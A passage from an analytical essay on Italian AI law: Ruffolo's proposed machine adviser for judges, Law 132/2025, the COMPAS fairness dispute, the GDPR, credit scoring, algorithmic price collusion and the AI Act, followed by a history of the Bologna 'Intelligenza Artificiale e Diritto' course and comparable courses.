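Critics also fear that a machine trained on past judgments would stop the law from developing. Ruffolo answers that a self-learning system can tell cases apart, reads whole judgments where many lawyers read only the summaries, and can follow social change through published material. The human judge can still innovate. But if most judges follow the machine's drafts, their judgments become the next training data, which will increasingly reinforce the machine's earlier conclusions. Ruffolo counts uniformity as an advantage, even in error, because a shared mistake is easier to spot, but every court in the country would repeat that mistake until someone spotted it.

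### Judges under Law 132/2025

Article 15 of Law 132/2025 reserves for judges all decisions on the interpretation and application of the law, on facts and evidence, and on the measures to adopt. The Ministry of Justice regulates the use of AI to organise court services and simplify judicial work. Until the AI Act is fully in effect, the Ministry also authorises the testing of AI in the ordinary courts.

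The article adopts the half of Ruffolo's proposal that almost nobody disputed. It neither forbids nor requires judges to read a machine's draft, and requiring them to would take a new procedural rule. Under the AI Act, systems are high-risk if they help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Ruffolo's adviser would clearly qualify, so its supplier would have to meet the Act's requirements as well as pass the official examination he proposes.

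Other Italian scholars have proposed something similar. According to Ruffolo's 2022 paper, the constitutional lawyer Filippo Donati would let AI calculate sums of money, reconstruct facts and draft decisions in simple, repetitive cases based on documents. Ruffolo also reports that Caravita, in *Social Network, formazione del consenso, intelligenza artificiale*, wanted courts to recruit engineers, computer scientists and physicists to build shared systems. Donati's version looks the most workable because it starts where mistakes are easiest to check and leaves out the duty to respond to the machine's output.

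The argument has since moved to tools that judges and lawyers use on their own initiative. On 2 December, NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, Greco (Cnf): «Nulli gli atti redatti con l’IA»* (2026) reported on a conference at which Francesco Greco, president of the national bar council, called Law 132/2025 insufficient. He said both lawyers and judges were abusing AI, and proposed making documents drafted with it void. The deputy justice minister, Francesco Paolo Sisto, said nobody could do without AI but intellectual work must stay with the professional. He pointed to the constitutional rules on who may judge, and wanted trials to rely more on oral evidence.

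Greco's remedy would be hard to apply. A court would have to find out how someone wrote a document, and a client could lose a good claim because their lawyer took a shortcut. Still, his complaint shows a gap in Ruffolo's plan, which assumes that the machine used in court is the one the state has approved. A round table at a Milan conference in October 2026, recorded in Radio Radicale's *Chi governa il giudice?* (2026), came closer to the present difficulty by discussing who decides how courts will work in the age of AI.

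Public offices faced the problem of automated decisions earlier, and Piergiuseppe Otranto covers them in lecture XIII. In 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled on a program that had assigned teachers to schools. It held that the people affected must be able to learn how such a program works, that an official must be able to check and overturn its result, and that the program must not discriminate. Law 132/2025 likewise allows AI to support an administrative decision but keeps the official responsible for it.

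### COMPAS and competing ideas of fairness

The second paper in lecture XI, by Lagioia and Sartor, is about COMPAS, a program that judges have used in sentencing. In 2013 Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing from the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him likely to reoffend, and the judge referred to this score when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he could not challenge the score because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, ruling that judges could consider such scores if they came with written warnings about their limits and did not determine the outcome.

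Ruffolo mentions the case briefly and stresses that the appeal court accepted COMPAS because it assisted a human judge who could correct it. The case also shows the weakness of that safeguard, since no one could establish how far the score had influenced the sentence.

Also in 2016, the American news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Both statements can be true, as an example with invented figures shows. A tool assesses two groups of 100 people and flags those it expects to reoffend.

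| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 48 of 60 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Others flagged | 8 of 40 (20%) | 14 of 70 (20%) |
| Everyone flagged | 56 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
| Flags that prove right | 48 of 56 (86%) | 24 of 38 (63%) |

The tool makes errors at the same rate in both groups, which is one reasonable definition of fairness. But a flag is much less reliable in group B, so a judge who treats all flags alike will be too harsh on flagged people from that group. The tool also flags people in group A more often, which violates statistical parity, the requirement that it flag both groups equally often.

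Suppose the designers make flags equally reliable in both groups. If the tool still catches 24 reoffenders in group B, it can wrongly flag only 4 other people there, since 24 of 28 is also 86%. It then wrongly flags 4 of 70 people in group B, about 6%, compared with 20% in group A. People in group A who would never have reoffended can fairly complain that they are over three times as likely to be flagged.

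If a share *p* of a group reoffends and the tool flags a share *s* of the reoffenders and *f* of the others, the share of flags that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Even when *s* and *f* are the same in both groups, this share depends on *p*. The conflict disappears only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool never flags anyone wrongly. Lagioia and Sartor discuss five fairness criteria, including statistical parity, equality of opportunity and calibration. Better programming cannot satisfy them all when the groups differ, so someone has to choose between them, and in a criminal court that choice should be public.

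Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. It allows tools that support a human assessment based on objective facts linked to a crime. Italy's code of criminal procedure was already stricter in one respect, because it bars expert evidence on a defendant's character or tendency to offend except when a court is dealing with the execution of a sentence or a security measure.

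### Personal data, credit and prices

Article 22 of the GDPR, which Monica Palmirani discusses in lecture III, limits only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. This is an obvious weakness, because a company can add an employee who approves whatever the program proposes. The article also covers only decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, and its exceptions are wide. It allows automated decisions that a contract makes necessary, that a law authorises or that the person consents to, although Ruffolo writes that the exceptions always depend on consent. The article's text gives people the right to human intervention and to contest the decision, but the right to an explanation appears only in a recital.

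The EU's Court of Justice has since fixed part of this problem. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. In 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian business, it held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data. A litigant could also use the reasoning in *SCHUFA* to argue that Ruffolo's machine adviser was making the decisions if judges almost always adopted its drafts.

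In lecture XVIII, Giusella Finocchiaro examines how AI fits the principles of data protection. The GDPR does not cover anonymous data, but a system that combines many sources may re-identify people. Data must be accurate, and errors in training data can affect people who never supplied any. A company must also collect data for a stated purpose, but developers often discover useful purposes later. This requirement is probably the hardest to reconcile with AI, because much of the value of machine learning comes from reusing data. The next two lectures also deal with privacy. Massimo Franzoni discusses conflicts between personal rights, and Andrea Amidei considers whether data read from the brain call for a right to "mental privacy".

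In Lecture XXII, on credit scoring, Laura Ammannati and Gian Luca Greco write about lending and Paola Manes about insurance. A scoring program can use far more information than a bank traditionally asks for. This may help people with no credit history, but it can also let a postcode serve as a proxy for ethnic origin. The AI Act classes the scoring of borrowers as high-risk, along with risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. From 20 November 2026, a newer EU directive on consumer credit lets borrowers ask for a human review and an explanation when a lender has assessed them automatically.

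Pietro Manzini's paper in lecture XXIV deals with pricing algorithms that collude. EU law bans agreements and concerted practices between competitors, so companies that use software to carry out a cartel are clearly liable. Liability is less clear when two self-learning programs separately learn that high prices are profitable. The economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello showed in simulations published in 2020 that simple programs can learn to keep prices high without communicating. Customers pay the same inflated price with or without an agreement. The AI Act does not address such cases, and Manzini asks whether the ban on abusing a dominant position could cover them.

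### The AI Act and Law 132/2025 in force

The AI Act applies in stages. Its bans took effect in February 2025 and its rules on general-purpose models in August 2025. Duties for high-risk systems used by courts and lenders were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as machinery on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as Camilla Burelli notes in *Commentario tematico del Regolamento (UE) 2024/1689 e della legge italiana* (2026), edited by D'Amico, Balaguer Callejón and colleagues. The original dates stand unless Parliament and the Council have adopted the change, so a bank or court can check the Act's consolidated text to see which dates apply.

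The high-risk rules require suppliers to control the quality of training data, keep records and design systems so that people can oversee them. They mention the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. People affected by most kinds of high-risk decision will be able to ask the user of the system for an explanation, even if a human made the final decision. This partly closes the gap in article 22. Suppliers must also look for bias, but the Act does not specify which measure of fairness to use.

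Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, adds rules for particular sectors. Lawyers and other professionals may use AI only to support their own work and must tell their clients about it. Copyright covers a work made with AI only if it results from the author's intellectual effort. Burelli finds that the law's general aims largely repeat those of the AI Act, and warns that readers may mistake an EU rule for an Italian one and overlook their right to rely on the EU text against a conflicting national law. The rule on judges is easier to defend against this criticism, because court procedure is mainly a national matter and the AI Act states only in a recital that the final decision must remain human.

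## The Bologna course and AI law as a university subject

In October 2021 Ruffolo began running a seminar course called "Intelligenza Artificiale e Diritto" (artificial intelligence and law) in Bologna's five-year law degree. Many contributors to the textbook taught in the course, and Ruffolo changed the topics each year.

### How the course works

For the first run, the University of Bologna scheduled twelve two-hour sessions between 6 October and 22 December 2021, in a hall at Palazzo Malvezzi and on Microsoft Teams. Students who attended at least two thirds of the sessions and passed a final test earned 3 of the 300 credits that the degree requires.

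The university organised the course with the Bologna bar association. Lawyers who registered could count their attendance towards their compulsory professional training. The hall had 20 seats for people from outside the university, including these lawyers. Anyone else could watch the stream.

Forty-nine people spoke that autumn, four or five to a session, so each had half an hour at most. Such short talks suit a survey of the field better than practice in solving cases. The crowding got worse, and in 2024 seven professors shared the two-hour session on contract law.

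For the course's second year, the University of Bologna (2022) lowered the attendance requirement from eight sessions to five and made the final test an oral exam. Four of that year's sessions were about online platforms, so a student could take the exam after attending only one session on another topic.

### Whether the book or the course came first

The dates suggest that the book's 26 *lezioni* were written before the seminar series, although the title implies that they were first given in a classroom. Mezzetti was finishing his introduction while television showed NASA's Perseverance rover landing on Mars in February 2021. He also cites an article from March and the Commission's April proposal for the AI Act, but he mentions no course. Ruffolo presented the seminar series at its first session, on 6 October.

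The course is unlikely to have run at Bologna earlier. Ruffolo's teaching page on the University of Bologna website lists 2010/11 and 2011/12, then nothing until 2021/22. Italian professors also often call a textbook *lezioni* even if they never delivered it as lectures. The preface by Mirko Degli Esposti could still mention lectures given elsewhere, but Giappichelli only lists it in the contents and does not put it online.

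The first programme did not follow the book closely. Twenty of the book's 33 authors taught that autumn, as did Mezzetti, but the other 28 speakers had not contributed to the book. Four of the twelve sessions dealt with health care and online platforms, but the book has no lecture on medical liability or platforms. None of the book's authors spoke at the session on predictive justice. The book has lectures on human enhancement, tax and credit scoring, but none of these topics had its own session.

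Ruffolo probably planned the book and the course at about the same time, drawing on the group he had gathered for his 2020 collection. The evidence does not support the idea that the book grew out of the course.

### What Ruffolo kept, added and dropped

The table counts sessions by the main subjects in their titles. A session with two main subjects counts twice.

| Subject | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
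|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil liability and autonomous vehicles | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| EU regulation of AI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Health care | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Online platforms | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Contract, companies and finance | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Courts and predictive justice | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Crime and policing | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Public administration | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Generative AI, copyright and patents | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

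Liability stayed in the course but got less time. In 2024 a single session had to cover the Civil Code, product liability and electronic personality. Ruffolo brought in two people who have doubted or rejected his use of article 2050 for AI. Procida Mirabelli di Lauro joined him for a liability session in 2023, and Salanitro joined him for one in 2024. Students who attended could hear the objections directly from these critics, which is better than reading about them in Ruffolo's footnotes.

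The course covered health care every year. The legal director of the Gemelli hospital in Rome spoke each time, and in 2022 a heart surgeon, a neurologist and an orthopaedic surgeon took part. Doctors already use AI to read scans and support diagnoses, so the omission of health care from the book looks like a mistake that Ruffolo corrected at once.

Sessions on platforms were most frequent in 2022 and 2023, when the EU had just adopted its Digital Services Act, on illegal and harmful content, and its Digital Markets Act, on the power of the largest platforms. Some, such as those on press freedom and fake news, were only partly about AI and were closer to communication law, which Ruffolo had taught for decades.

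Generative AI entered the course when the University of Bologna (2023) announced a session for November 2023 with ChatGPT as its case study. Italy's data protection authority had temporarily stopped ChatGPT that spring, and the authority's president and vice-president both taught in the course's sessions on platforms that autumn. The same programme included a session on the metaverse, but the next year's did not.

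Copyright became a major subject in the University of Bologna's *Ciclo di seminari 2024* (2024). One session dealt with the protection authors should have when AI systems are trained on their works, and another with works and inventions that AI produces. At the first session, Marilu Capparelli of Google spoke alongside Matteo Fedeli, head of SIAE, which collects royalties for Italian authors and publishers. The course therefore included a second opinion on copyright, which the book does not.

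The course came to give less time to criminal law, the courts and public administration. In 2023 predictive justice and predictive policing shared a two-hour session with company boards and credit scoring, and none of the five speakers was a judge or a professor of criminal law. By 2024 none of the three subjects appeared in the session titles, though Antonio Gullo, a professor of criminal law, spoke in the session on the AI Act.

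This is odd, because Ruffolo's machine adviser for judges is among his most original ideas, and in 2024 Parliament was considering the bill that became Law 132/2025, which has an article on judges. The most likely reason is lack of room, since the course kept to twelve sessions while the EU kept passing laws. But a lawyer is more likely to encounter AI in a court file or a decision by a public office than in the metaverse.

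No session in any of the four years was about employment, and no labour lawyer spoke, though the book closes with a short lecture on work. Google sent a lawyer every year, and staff from Uber, Meta, Johnson & Johnson and Mediaset appeared in some years. Officials from regulators provided some balance, but no speaker came from a trade union or a consumer association.

Twenty of the book's authors taught in the course in 2021, followed by 15, 14 and 13 in the next three years. Eleven taught in all four years, including Amidei, Sartor, Monica Palmirani and Giusella Finocchiaro. The university lists Ruffolo's teaching in the law degree again from 16 September to 9 December 2025, which suggests that the course ran for a fifth year.

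### From the 2020 collection to the 2024 volumes

Ruffolo's first large book on AI law as a whole was the 2020 collection *Intelligenza artificiale*, whose full title means "Artificial intelligence: the law, rights, ethics". Its back cover says that the time is ripe for an "organic foundation" of AI law and presents the book as a contribution to it. The contributors included fifteen full professors, the presidents of the Council of State and of the Milan court, and several company heads.

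In one of the two prefaces, the civil lawyer Guido Alpa calls the collection a true treatise and praises its originality. He also writes that manuals on the legal problems of AI already existed, and because he admires the book, this is good evidence that Ruffolo was not the first to write one.

The 2021 textbook covers many of the same topics as the earlier collection in numbered lectures, most of them five to fifteen pages long. The collection was already presented as readable for non-specialists, so the main change was a format that a teacher could divide up by week.

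In 2024 Ruffolo and Amidei wrote a two-volume work themselves. The first volume, *Diritto dell'intelligenza artificiale. Vol. 1* (2024), came out in October and covers civil and criminal liability, electronic personality, the GDPR, the AI Act, contracts made by algorithms and autonomous vehicles. Two authors can keep to one line of argument and one vocabulary in a way that the 33 contributors to the 2021 lectures could not. They can also treat the AI Act as law, which nobody could do in 2021. The new volume is now the better starting point for Ruffolo's position on liability, while the lectures remain useful for their range and for the other contributors' views.

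Luiss, a private university in Rome, published both volumes through its own press and launched them in March 2025. The invitation to the launch, *Intelligenza artificiale tra diritto e mercato* (Luiss, 2025), lists six speakers, five of whom had taught in Ruffolo's Bologna course. The launch shows that his network reached Rome, but it is weak evidence of what independent readers think of the books.

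### Older roots and rival courses

Scholars at Bologna were studying AI and law long before Ruffolo turned to it. They worked in legal informatics, the field of Sartor and Palmirani. They first asked how computers could represent and apply legal rules, and later took on the legal problems that computers cause. Sartor published an introduction to AI and law in 1996, a quarter of a century before the *XXVI lezioni*. In the preface to a newer textbook, *L'intelligenza artificiale e il diritto*, Sartor (2022) thanks Enrico Pattaro for supporting this research when the subject was still largely unexplored.

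Sartor's textbook focuses more on technology and less on law than Ruffolo's. Its first 60 pages explain what AI is and how it works, including reasoning with rules and several kinds of machine learning. The part on the law that governs AI takes about a dozen pages. The last chapter covers the prediction of judgments and tools for lawyers, such as Claudette, a program that analyses legal documents. Sartor deliberately leaves out references to the debate among legal scholars, which makes up most of Ruffolo's book. A student would need to read both books to understand how AI works and to work out who pays when it injures a pedestrian.

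Other books appeared at nearly the same time as Ruffolo's. In November 2020 Pacini published another volume called *Intelligenza artificiale*, in which Giancarlo Taddei Elmi traces a path from AI as a "thing" to AI as a "person", and Alfonso Contaldo and Flavio Campara explain how expert systems developed. Antonio D'Aloia, who wrote on enhancement for Ruffolo, edited his own collection, *Intelligenza artificiale e diritto*, which was in press by January 2021.

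LUISS has its own course, "Macchine intelligenti e diritto" (intelligent machines and law), with its own manual. Giappichelli's *Prefazione* to the manual presents AI as a skill that law graduates need to find and keep work. The middle part therefore covers judges, advocates and notaries in turn, then public administration and legislation, the last two of which have little or no place in Ruffolo's later programmes. None of the manual's fourteen chapters has a title about civil liability or contract, although one is about self-driving cars.

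Newer courses differ a good deal in what they ask of students:

- **Modena:** Gianluigi Fioriglio is to teach "Diritto e intelligenza artificiale" from 2026/27, according to Fioriglio's *Curriculum vitae*. Fioriglio comes from legal informatics and has published in that field since 2004.
- **Pavia:** The Università di Pavia combines logical models of law with the regulation of AI, and students who attend can earn marks for case studies and formal debates.
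- **Pisa:** The Università di Pisa's *E-legal LAB* adds technology workshops to 12 existing law courses, so that students meet AI inside the subjects they already take.
- **Naples:** In the Scuola Superiore Meridionale's *IA, etica e diritto*, a 2026 course for doctoral and honours students, teachers set readings for each class. Participation counts for 60% of a doctoral student's mark and a final presentation for 40%.

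Bologna has also added courses that do not depend on Ruffolo. In 2025/26 the same law degree offered a second seminar, *Artificial Intelligence for Law*, which covers the technology first, then automated decisions and rights. A separate degree in legal studies has a *Laboratory of Artificial Intelligence for Lawyers*, where students practise using language models and learn to guard against invented answers, bias and excessive delegation. Ruffolo's half-hour talks do not directly teach these skills, which graduates starting work in 2026 will probably need almost immediately.

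### Ruffolo's part in founding the subject

Beginning when he was close to 80, Ruffolo edited a major collection and a textbook within two years, ran a course that people could follow from hundreds of kilometres away, and then co-wrote a two-volume work. The university's page lists two recent theses he supervised, one on human enhancement in civil law and one on DABUS, an AI system whose creator tried to have it recognised as an inventor.

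The claim that Ruffolo helped found AI law rests more on colleagues' praise. Mezzetti, who credits him with a decisive part, directs the school that hosts the course, coordinates the law degree and spoke in all four programmes. Alpa spoke twice in 2024. Both know the work well and may be right, but neither is a detached judge. Because Sartor's research came much earlier and other books appeared in 2020 and 2021, Ruffolo can defensibly be called "a founder" only of the part of AI law that starts from private law, especially liability.

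There is little evidence that the textbook is used outside Ruffolo's circle. None of the four Bologna programmes lists it as a set text. The law school at Padua put the back cover of the 2020 collection on its e-learning site, so a teacher there may have used that book, but Paolo Moro, one of Ruffolo's authors, teaches at Padua. The Naples reading lists, which are more independent, include articles by Al Mureden, Amidei and Antonio Uricchio, who all wrote for the textbook, but none of Ruffolo's own books. The articles by Al Mureden and Uricchio first appeared in 2019 in a special section on AI that Ruffolo co-edited for the journal *Giurisprudenza italiana*.
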